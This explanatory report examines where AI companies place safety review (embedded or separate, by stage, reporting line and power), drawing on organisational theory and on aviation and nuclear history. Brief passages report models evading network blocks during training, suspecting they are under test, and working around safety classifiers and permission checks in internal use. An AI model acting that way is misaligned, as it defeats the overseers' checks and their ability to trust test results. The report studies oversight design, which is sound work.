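# How young industries decide where safety review belongs, and what this shows about AI companies

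## Who reviews safety, when, and with what power

Safety review means finding out what harm a product could do and judging whether the company should go ahead with it. Any company that builds a hazardous technology, such as an aircraft, a drug or a reactor, has to decide who does this work, when they look at the product, and what happens if they object. Older industries have mostly settled these questions, but AI companies keep changing their answers.

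A company about to train a new AI model can put its safety reviewers inside the research division, alongside the people who train the model and under the same boss, or in a separate unit that answers to somebody with no stake in the training schedule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, merged its safety and research teams under one leader in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), the company's chief research officer wanted safety staff to shape decisions earlier, while critics said that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

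A company's safety function is the people whose job is to find and judge hazards, whatever their team is called. The line organisation is the chain of managers responsible for building and shipping the product. Embedded review is safety review by people inside the teams that build the product. Separate review is safety review by a unit outside the chain of command of the teams it reviews.

The usual argument for embedding safety reviewers in the teams they review is that people close to the work see more of it, and sooner. The usual argument for separating them is independence, meaning that the teams under review don't control the reviewers' funding, appointment or authority. Independence matters because of production pressure, the influence of schedule, cost and competition on safety decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety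 teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

### Stage, reporting line and power

The question of where safety review belongs bundles together three choices, and a company can make each of them without touching the others.

Safety review arrangements differ in three ways. The first is the stage of development at which reviewers look at the work. The second is the reporting line, meaning whom the head of the safety function answers to and who controls that person's budget and career. The third is the reviewers' power, which has roughly three levels.

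- Advice. The reviewers say what they think, and a line manager may read it and carry on.
- Ownership of requirements. The reviewers write the rules that the product must meet, and nobody else may waive them. Engineers call an office with this power a technical authority. A manager who wants an exception has to ask for it and give reasons.
- Veto. The reviewers can stop a particular piece of work. A veto usually operates at a gate, a point in development that work may not pass until a named person or body has approved it.

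The argument over OpenAI's merger conflates these choices. The company's reason for the merger is that safety staff should be involved earlier, while critics object to its effect on whom those staff report to and how much power they have. Both could be right, since a separate unit can start work on the first day of a project and an embedded team can hold a veto, though neither arrangement is easy to maintain.

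### The same hazard report under three arrangements

In a hypothetical case, an engineer reading the logs partway through training notices that the model gets around a network block and downloads the answer from the internet in about one of every 2,000 tasks. The engineer writes a one-page report. The rate is based on a real one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported attempts of this kind in about 0.05% of training episodes for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, and successes in about 0.01%.

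Suppose the safety reviewers sit in the research division, take part from the start, report to the head of research and can only advise. They hear of the problem within the hour. If the fix is a patch to the training software, it is probably in place by evening, and no other arrangement would do as well. But the fix may mean going back to an earlier copy of the model and losing ten days. The head of research, who has promised the chief executive a launch date, then has to decide whether the fix is worth the delay. The reviewers can only argue their case, and nobody has to tell anyone outside the division about the problem.

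The reviewers could instead work in a separate unit that answers to the board, can veto release, and first sees the model two weeks before launch. By then the engineer's report would be an old ticket in the research team's files, and unless someone passed it on, the unit would depend on its own tests. If it ran 400 test tasks, each with the same 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering the behaviour as a training task, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^400, or about 18%. If the unit did see the behaviour, it could stop the launch, which the embedded advisers could not. But the company's own staff would already have been using the model for two months, and retraining would take much longer than ten days.

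The job could instead go to a technical authority outside research that has no say over launches but controls the requirements models must meet. One requirement might be that no model gets access to company systems if it evades access controls in more than one task in 10,000. The engineer's report would then show that the model exceeds the limit by a factor of five. The head of research would have to fix the model or ask in writing for a waiver, which the authority could refuse or grant on condition that the model runs without a network connection. The authority has this power only because someone thought of the rule beforehand. If no requirement covered the report, the authority could only advise.

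### What a reviewer can learn and change at each stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages that overlap considerably, from collecting data to monitoring after release. For safety review, it is more useful to add a planning stage at the start and to separate a company's own use of a model from its release to outsiders. Broadly, reviewers know least about a system in the early stages, when developers can still change the most.

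During planning there is no model to test, so a reviewer has only earlier models and forecasts to go on. The company is choosing how large a model to train, on what data, and how much effort to put into safety training. Objections are easiest to act on at this point, when the reviewer can ask for a smaller model or have the developers remove dangerous material from the training data. Planning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot revise its choices once the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends a risk analysis before development for this reason. It adds that the safety gap, roughly the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, grows as models get larger. A reviewer who judges the plan by how the safeguarded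 model should behave will therefore underestimate the risk.

Pretraining is the long, expensive part of building a model. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet a finished product. Developers save snapshots along the way, and a reviewer can test these for dangerous capabilities. The reviewer can still ask the company to change the remaining training data, tighten security around the weights or stop the run. Stopping leaves very expensive machines idle, so a reviewer who can only advise will need strong evidence.

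Later training, or post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward good outputs while penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification, so they can act on an objection in the next round. This stage also provides the most evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training and used an older model to summarise and score them. Several researchers then read summaries and transcripts at many points during the run. In a sample that size, a behaviour that occurs once in 2,000 transcripts appears a hundred times or more. A separate unit could also do this reading if the research team gave it the logs.

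A reviewer who joins late in post-training may find that the model's important properties are already fixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of language models, found that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from other stages such as reinforcement learning. This was an informal update about one family of models, and the result surprised the team, so it is limited evidence on its own.

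The next stage is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, for work such as AI research, and some never to be released. They judged that governance of this stage appeared to be absent at the time, but that the word "deploy" in many laws and bills could be interpreted to include it.

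A reviewer at this stage can watch the model do real work while the company still holds every copy, and can restrict what the model may touch or send it back for more training. The danger is that the model may already have access to the company's code and systems. Anthropic previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added an early review and kept the model out of its agentic tools, in which a model acts on a computer by itself, for 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments and recommended going ahead. Research leadership had the final say and reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

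By Anthropic's own account, the gate missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The company says that rare behaviours take a great many transcripts to find, that a small test group can't reproduce the variety of everyday use, and that the 24-hour limit pushed testers to look for blatant failures. It plans to keep the gate and improve it. An early review seems useful, but a day leaves little time to find rare behaviours.

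At release, the reviewer finally has the finished product, including its safeguards, and the remaining remedies are mostly additions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says a regulator could still require more tests, more safeguards around the model, or further post-training. It also suggests testing during the training run to identify threats sooner. A company can also give users different levels of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

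Tests at this point have their own weakness, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), objects to leaving so much to the release decision. Aerospace manufacturers test their products against bird strikes before release, but the test is one step in a much longer argument. Safety cases for AI alignment tend to argue that a finished model does nothing bad once deployed, with less attention to whether its developers made careful decisions throughout. On this view, a reviewer who arrives at the end is short of evidence as well as time, because much of the evidence for safety should come from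 examining decisions as the developers make them.

After release, reviewers monitor the model to learn what people do with it and how it behaves outside the test suite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Some behaviour is too rare for ordinary tests to catch. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by updating it, adding a filter or withdrawing it. If the company has released the weights, it can do little beyond applying what it learned to its next release.

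### Young and mature sectors

A mature sector is an industry whose safety requirements, review points and responsible roles stay the same when companies reorganise. An airline, for example, must still carry out its scheduled inspections after it reorganises. In a young sector, a reorganisation can move the review to another stage or take away the reviewer's power. An outsider can identify a mature sector by its agreed tests, fixed requirements, recognised profession and checks by an outside body.

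AI has no agreed tests. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that standards for outside assessment were at an early stage, though changing fast. Methods and effort varied widely, and some benchmarks had leaked into training data. Companies and evaluators usually worked under confidential one-off contracts, and neither side typically published details of the threats it was testing for.

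The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. A framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, and the company can rewrite it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of zero for evaluation frequency because it set no interval between tests, in time or in computing power. The company said only that it typically repeats them "as a frontier AI nears or completes training". Law has begun to make some of these requirements harder to change. By September 2026, Anthropic had a compliance framework covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

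Many people test AI models for a living, but formal oversight of AI auditors is still at the proposal stage. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set up a programme to accredit auditors and a body to audit their work.

Outside checking is further along, though weak. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues also report that participation was voluntary, that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and that companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders review them again. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. The September 2026 models are consistent with this account. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers contributed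 to its risk findings and its launch decision.

In late 2026, AI has partial versions of two of the four signs of a mature industry, written requirements and outside checks, and lacks the other two. It is therefore a young sector, and reorganising a company can still change how much safety review its models get.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on where an AI company should put its reviewers, and each is useful for different questions. Organisational theory can explain why embedded and separate review each tend to go wrong. Histories of older industries show what pushed them to decide where review belonged, and how long those decisions lasted. Accident investigators can read memos and question witnesses, so their findings are the best guide to what happened to a particular warning, but they cover only organisations where something went badly wrong. Statistical studies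 can test across many companies whether a risk officer's reporting line is correlated with better results. Interviews and surveys record what people inside technology companies say happens when someone raises a problem. The record of reorganisations at AI companies shows what changed and the reasons given, though the effects may differ from those reasons. Written rules set out what a company must do, at which stage and on whose decision, but don't show whether anyone does it.

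## Organisational theory on why a safety team is hard to place

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, staff of the United States Congress wanted to judge NASA's reform plans. They asked David Woods, who studies how people manage complex and dangerous systems, how to design a safety organisation. Woods had advised the accident investigators, but he was not prepared for the question. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2006) answered that a safety organisation has to meet four requirements.

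- Independent. It challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. For this it needs funding that headquarters does not control, and leaders whom someone outside the normal chain of command appoints and holds to account.
- Involved. It takps part in everyday decisions, for example by owning technical standards, granting waivers or deciding what counts as an anomaly.
- Informed. It finds out how people really do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine, and what is changing.
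- Informative. It uses that knowledge to correct managers' picture of the risks and to direct money and effort to the weak points.

These requirements conflict. A team that questions a plan brings unwelcome news and slows decisions, so managers tend to keep it out of important meetings and busy with statistics nobody needs, which leaves it independent but uninformed. Giving the team a seat among senior managers doesn't solve this, and Woods thinks it can make things worse by cutting the team off from operations. Embedded reviewers can easily be involved and informed, while separate reviewers find it easier to be independent and to get a hearing from senior managers. Woods wants a team to have all four qualities at once and expects "constructive tension" at best.

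### Cold water and an empty gun

Woods calls the everyday form of this problem "cold water and an empty gun". The safety team throws cold water by asking questions that stop progress towards a production goal. Its gun is empty because it has little to offer when line managers ask what they should do instead, given their deadline and budget. Managers learn that talking to the safety team takes time and doesn't help, so they stop doing it.

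In an AI company, a reviewer might report that a model evades access controls but lack the engineers to write a fix and the computing time to test it. Woods proposes giving the safety organisation its own substantial resources and letting it decide how to use them to help the line organisation. This would be difficult for a company's leaders, because they would be paying a group to question their priorities.

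The safety team's standing also changes over time. Just after a failure, the team feels able to raise problems even when this hurts production. As memory of the failure fades, production pressure takes over again and safety margins shrink unnoticed. Woods adds that investment in safety matters most when a company is under pressure, because the company is then most likely to cut corners, but this is also when it has the least money and time to spare.

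In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson explain why the decline in safety is hard to see from inside an organisation. Close oversight brings the accident rate down, and the low rate then makes oversight look expensive and unnecessary. When managers cut it, accidents don't rise at once, so the cut seems harmless. By the time accidents return, nobody connects them with a decision made years earlier. Marais and Leveson recommend measuring risk continuously to set the level of oversight, and tying safety goals to outside standards that managers can't quietly lower.

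All of this comes from reasoning about accidents, many of them at NASA. Woods did not test his four requirements on a sample of organisations, and we can't learn from failures alone how many safety teams coped well with the same conflict.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two older schools of thought disagree about how much any arrangement can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however careful its operators are. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little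 time to step in.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require control in different places. In a complex system, people on the spot need the freedom to work out what is happening, but tight coupling requires central rules that everyone follows immediately. He thought an organisation could not fully do both. He also doubted that extra layers of checking would help much, since they make the system more complicated and encourage people to take risks.

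High reliability theory began as an optimistic reply. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seemed to have few accidents despite serious hazards. They credited habits such as constant attention to failure, reluctance to simplify and deference to whoever knows most. In a crisis, decisions move to the people closest to the problem, and on a carrier even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. The theory offers the best case for embedded reviewers, provided they have the power to stop the work.

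The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues reject parts of both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). They point out that Perrow's classification predicts the wrong accident rates. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and manufacturing as simpler, yet commercial flying is very safe and many oil refineries and chemical plants are not. They also say he was wrong to treat redundancy as the main way of making a system safer, because engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the coupling.

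Their objection to high reliability theory matters more for AI. Its researchers chose organisations with good records and assumed that the habits they saw were the cause. Those organisations also had unusual advantages, including stable technology, nearly complete technical knowledge and a mission that put safety first or nearly first. The space shuttle was at the other extreme. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that NASA had not fully resolved, in a system with just over 4,000 components of the most critical kind. A company training a new AI model has incomplete knowledge and strong competitors, so it is more like the shuttle than an aircraft carrier in peacetime.

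Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. The Mars Polar Lander was lost although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced normal sensor noise as they unfolded, the software registered this as a landing, and the engines shut down too early. Reviewers embedded in the leg team and the software team could each have approved their own part. Someone has to review the whole system, which is a reason for separate review even when independence is not a concern.

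The carrier example suggests a way to divide the power. A sailor can safely make the decision alone because it only moves things towards a safe state. By contrast, a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft, and so needs information that only the wider system has. Pausing a training run is more like the carrier decision, since it costs money but rarely creates a new danger. An AI company could therefore let embedded reviewers pause work on their own authority, and let people with a wider view decide whether to resume.

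### How reviewers get used to a hazard

Reviewers placed close to the work may stop recognising its hazards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found reason to think so in the records of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that she expected to find managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. In the archives, which held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she instead found people following the rules.

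Engineers saw unexpected damage to the seals after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and set a numerical limit for the damage. The next flight came back safely, so the decision became a precedent, and they raised the limit when worse damage appeared. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance and describes the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who argued against the final launch had themselves judged the risk acceptable in earlier assessments.

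Vaughan's account changes what one would want from a safety team. If she is right, giving the engineers a veto would have done nothing for years, because they agreed with the managers. It might have helped only on the last night, when some of them objected. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described managers overriding worried engineers, and a veto is the natural remedy for that problem.

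Separate reviewers did no better, partly because a reviewer who depends on other people's summaries also takes on their idea of what is normal. The lowest level of NASA's launch review involved thick packs of charts and a day of argument, but the top level saw only two pages and spent ten minutes on them. Outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected rarely and heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

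Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch most strongly, complained to Vaughan that her account made the participants "sound like puppets". Her account is also a study of one organisation, though Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, argues that the loss of Columbia had the same causes. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study, reports something similar in hospitals. One participant recalled a clinician who had arrived from elsewhere and found the rules for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. The clinician said that after a while you just accept that this is how things are done. Embedded reviewers may therefore be most useful when they are new.

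### Safety offices that exist for outsiders

A company may want a safety team mainly because regulators, investors or the public expect one, rather than to find hazards. This is called symbolic compliance. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures reflect society's ideas of what a proper organisation looks like, and that adopting them brings legitimacy and resources. To keep such a structure from getting in the way, the organisation separates it from the daily work, which carries on as before.

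Law can encourage organisations to adopt formal procedures. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which led employers to adopt such procedures. The law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance (Talking About Organizations, *Organizations and Law*). AI companies are in a similar position when they write their own frontier safety frameworks and decide whether they have kept to them.

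Research on safety professionals suggests that work done for show is a normal part of the job. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish what an organisation does in the name of safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, which may or may not prevent harm. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks, often could not say what a task was for, and saw line managers' objectives take priority over their advice. A symbolic safety office could even do harm if setting one up makes managers feel freer to take risks, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

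### Why young companies keep moving the function

Everything above applies to old companies too. Several other theories help explain why young companies move their safety teams so often, although none of them was written about safety teams.

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organisations fail more often than old ones, partly because their members have to invent their roles and learn to work with strangers. An airline can hire a safety manager who has done the job elsewhere, but the first person to run safety at an AI company had no established profession to draw on and had to work out by trial what the job was and whom to report to. Stinchcombe also observed that organisations keep features from the period in which they were founded, so an early choice can remain in place after the reasons for it have gone.

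William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied industrial innovation in the 1970s, described how companies make frequent large changes to their products and stay loosely organised until their industry settles on a dominant design. After that, companies compete more on cost and efficiency, and jobs and procedures become fixed. A review gate depends on the stages of development staying the same. For example, if an AI company uses a model internally before releasing it, a review at public release comes too late for some hazards.

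In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The same trade-off exists within the development of a single AI model. It gives companies a reason to start review earlier after a missed hazard and to wait for better evidence after a false alarm.

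Growth also tends to pull safety staff out of the product teams, because their work becomes more specialised. In a company of 40 people, the one person who worries about safety sits with everyone else. At 2,000 people there may be 50 such staff, who need a manager, a budget and a place on the organisation chart, so the company has to choose a reporting line it didn't need before.

Faster releases give companies a reason to move reviewers back into development teams. If a separate review takes three weeks and a company releases a model every six months, the review takes up about 12% of the cycle. If releases come every six weeks, it takes up half, and managers will want reviewers to work alongside the developers. Marais and Leveson add that the faster a new technology changes, the further understanding of its safety falls behind, so reviewers have less time when they need more. A growing company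 that also releases more often has reasons both to separate reviewers from developers and to keep them together, and may well reorganise more than once even if nobody has changed their mind about safety.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how access and power interact. Suppose a company's products contain 100 hazards. Embedded reviewers notice 80 but get action on only 20, because they answer to the head of the product team. Separate reviewers notice 40 and get action on 30.

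| Arrangement | Hazards noticed | Share of those acted on | Hazards acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Separate | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Separate, after losing access | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| Separate, also told everything the embedded team finds | 88 | 75% | 66 |

The separate team does better at first, although it notices half as many hazards. If the product teams stop inviting it to meetings and it notices only 20 hazards, it falls behind the embedded team, even though its formal power is unchanged. The two teams do equally well when the separate team notices about 27 hazards. An organisation chart would not show the difference between the second and third rows.

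In the last row, the separate team keeps its power and receives every report from the embedded team. The embedded reviewers miss 20 hazards, and the separate team notices 40% of those, or 8, which brings the total to 88. This assumes that a hazard the embedded team misses is no harder than any other for the separate team to spot, but both teams may use the same tests or share an idea of what is normal. Leveson and colleagues describe a physical example of this kind of dependence in Challenger, whose booster joint had a second seal as a backup. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail, and having a backup had made the managers overconfident.

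If the separate team notices only hazards that the embedded team also notices, the two teams together notice 80 and the company acts on 60. That is still twice as many as it acts on when the separate team works alone, so most of the gain comes from passing on information and little from having a second team look for hazards.

Two other assumptions matter more. One is that embedded reviewers pass on everything, even though the reports may embarrass their boss. If they pass on a random half, the separate team knows of 64 hazards and gets action on 48. The other is that managers still act on three-quarters of the reports when there are more than twice as many. If managers tire of the reports and the share falls below about 34%, the combined arrangement does worse than the separate team alone. The example also counts every hazard equally and leaves out that embedded reviewers usually find problems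 earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

### Predictions

If Woods's cycle is right, safety teams should gain budget, rank or authority soon after an accident and lose them during long periods without one or when schedules are tight. Changes that mostly follow the arrival of a new chief executive and are unrelated to accidents would be evidence against it.

Embedded and separate teams can also be expected to fail in different ways. Accident investigators should find written warnings that managers set aside in companies with embedded reviewers, and should more often find that the warning never reached the reviewers in companies where they were separate. If separate teams knew about the hazard and were ignored as often as embedded ones, a different reporting line gives reviewers less power than its supporters think.

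If deviance were being normalised, the records would show a limit moving a little at a time, with newcomers objecting more than long-serving staff. Perrow's theory is more pessimistic and implies that complex, tightly coupled systems will have serious accidents however they are organised. High reliability researchers would expect fewer accidents where people close to the hazard can stop the work, though testing this in stable industries would not settle whether it holds for AI.

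If many safety offices are symbolic, having one should be a poor predictor of a company's results. The office's budget, its access to information and how often it has changed a decision should be better predictors. A statistical study that records only whether the office exists would then find weak or mixed effects.

The theories about young industries predict that companies will move the safety function less often once the product has settled and an outside body has set the requirements. These theories would be less credible if mature industries moved it just as often, or if AI companies stopped moving it while their products were still changing quickly.

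## How aviation, nuclear power and medicines settled safety review

American aircraft makers, electricity companies and drug companies once judged the safety of their own products largely as they saw fit. All three industries now have requirements and review points that stay in place when a company reorganises, though they got there by different routes. This section compares where review was first placed inside the companies, what moved it, what form it eventually took, and what still changes.

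### Aviation

In the early 1920s an American aircraft maker could sell a new design without anyone's permission. Its own designer and test pilot decided whether the aircraft was fit to fly. The industry itself asked for federal rules, because few people would buy tickets while flying was so obviously dangerous. The Department of Commerce began to examine designs under the Air Commerce Act of 1926 and issued its first type certificate the next year. A type certificate records the government's finding that a design meets published safety standards. Each aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate as it leaves the factory.

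The government soon needed help with the checking. It appointed 50 private doctors in 1927 to examine pilots, and in 1940 it began appointing engineers employed by manufacturers to check designs. In 1956 it started delegating checks to whole companies. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon that year, killing 128 people. In 1958 Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inherited the delegation scheme and kept widening it. An FAA chronology records the same justification for each expansion, which was faster service at lower cost to the government. Safety review in aviation therefore never moved fully outside the manufacturers, because the government authorized them and their employees to do part of it.

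### How an engineer can work for a manufacturer and the FAA

Suppose an engineer at an aircraft maker has to check a test report on a wing's strength. The current regulations, in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, make this possible in six steps.

1. The FAA sets the strength requirements. Neither the engineer nor the employer can change them.
2. The company applies for an authorisation and submits a manual that lists the checks its unit of delegated staff will do and the training they need. The unit can't start work until the FAA approves the manual.
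3. The company assigns the engineer to the unit. The engineer still draws a company salary but represents the head of the FAA when doing a delegated check. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present system, calls such people "legally distinct" from their employer while they do this work.
4. The engineer compares the report with the requirements and approves or refuses it. The FAA reserves some findings for its own staff, and the unit can't issue a certificate until they have made them.
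5. The company must give the engineer enough authority and keep other duties from interfering. An engineer who comes under pressure can go straight to the FAA.
6. After approval, the company tracks problems in service and reports unsafe conditions. The FAA may inspect at any time and may end the authorisation for any reason.

The engineer can serve both the employer and the regulator because the engineer decides only whether the data meet a rule that the company does not control, without weighing safety against a delivery date. The employer controls the funding, but the engineer's authority comes from the regulator, so a manager who overrules the engineer ends up without a valid approval.

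The power to appoint reviewers, the other part of independence, has shifted between the FAA and the companies. The FAA used to choose individual engineers. Under the 2005 rule, it approved the organisation and the company chose the people. The FAA reviewed those choices at first, but expected to stop once a company had shown that it chose well. A 2020 law again gave the FAA a say in who joins these units at makers of large aircraft.

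The same law, which followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, also dealt with pressure on the engineers. FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) turned the law's rules on this into procedures for all companies with delegated units. Interference includes changing an engineer's pay, duties or location for reporting a concern. Assigning other work that conflicts with the delegated checks also counts, whatever the manager intended. Each year the company must survey every unit member anonymously about unreported interference. It must pass any allegation to the FAA within two business days, investigate within 30 days and report the result within another 15. The FAA then has up to 75 days to accept or reject the findings, so a case can take about four months. At makers of large aircraft, a supervisor who interferes can be personally fined.

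A weakness of this process is that the investigator is an administrator of the company's own unit. In 2023 the FAA added a second internal review to check that the facts support any finding of no interference. Four months is also a long time for an engineer who must keep working for the same manager.

People have objected to delegation for decades. At a hearing in 1973, Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, replied that the problems it had seen generally came from how the programme was run, not from delegation itself. When the FAA proposed the 2005 rule, 14 of 36 commenters opposed it, including two unions that represent FAA staff. One commenter predicted that checking a company's system instead of its technical work would eventually reduce safety. The FAA disagreed,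 saying that delegated organisations' approvals were as good as its own and that delegation freed its staff for more critical tasks.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the agency issued them in alternating weeks for some aircraft, which allowed a rare direct comparison between a company and its regulator. FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and the agency returned the task to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026. This is decent evidence that a closely watched company can do a final factory check as well as its regulator. It is weaker evidence about design reviews, where the judgements are harder, or about what Boeing would do if the FAA were not comparing the results.

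The episode also shows that who signs a certificate can still change in a mature sector. The person who signed changed three times in seven years, while the certificate, the standard behind it and the point in production at which somebody had to sign it stayed the same. The scope of delegation also continues to grow. NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, reported that in late 2025 the FAA extended it to some certification of pilots and other airmen.

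Certification mostly covers the product, while safety management systems, which aviation adopted later, cover how a company finds hazards in its daily work. The company describes an operation, lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each hazard is, decides on controls and checks whether they work. A named senior executive is accountable for the system, which puts responsibility inside the line organisation. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, Congress told the FAA to require such systems at airlines. The FAA issued that rule in 2015 and extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2024.

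Flying became much safer over this period. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other industries for lessons, counted 14 to 15 major airline accidents a year in the 1950s and four to five by 1991. Flights increased ten- to twentyfold in that time, so the accident rate per flight fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 65. Certification and delegation don't account for all of this improvement. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines, and radar, simulators and better weather forecasts arrived in the same decades. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019) gives most weight to another practice, in which investigators published the cause of each accident and regulators made the remedy compulsory. Aircraft makers also had a strong commercial motive to improve safety, since only about a fifth of Americans in the 1950s were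 willing to fly.

### Nuclear power

Electricity companies at first ran reactors with much the same managers and habits as their coal plants. Operating staff did most of the safety work, and the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) provided the outside check. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it as regulator.

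The AEC tried to manage this conflict by reorganising. In 1961 it put regulation under a director separate from the general manager who ran everything else, and in 1963 it moved the regulatory staff to a different location. But both officials still answered to the same commissioners, and through the 1960s critics called the rules on radiation, reactor design and siting too lax. By 1973 the AEC was asking for a legal split. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor agencies, date the law that split the AEC to 11 October 1974 and the start of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to 19 January 1975. No accident forced the change. According to the NRC, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted it, presumably because neither side gained from a regulator that the public didn't trust.

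A 1970 rule required companies' quality assurance staff to report to a level of management high enough to keep them independent of cost and schedule when these conflicted with safety. Companies could choose any structure that met this condition.

Neither reform prevented the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, at a reactor the new regulator had licensed a year earlier. A presidential panel recommended that the industry also police itself, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

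INPO's main tool is the peer evaluation, in which a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch operators in the control room and the simulator, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with INPO's written standards. They discuss the problems they find with plant managers and report to the company's chief executive. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives learn all the plants' grades at a private conference. Around 2011, INPO was inspecting 66 sites every 24 months.

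INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment, because the conference is compulsory and the heads of badly run plants have to answer to their peers. INPO also affects where chief executives direct their attention. Michael Morris, who ran a company with both nuclear and coal plants, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but was less sure about two of his coal units. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

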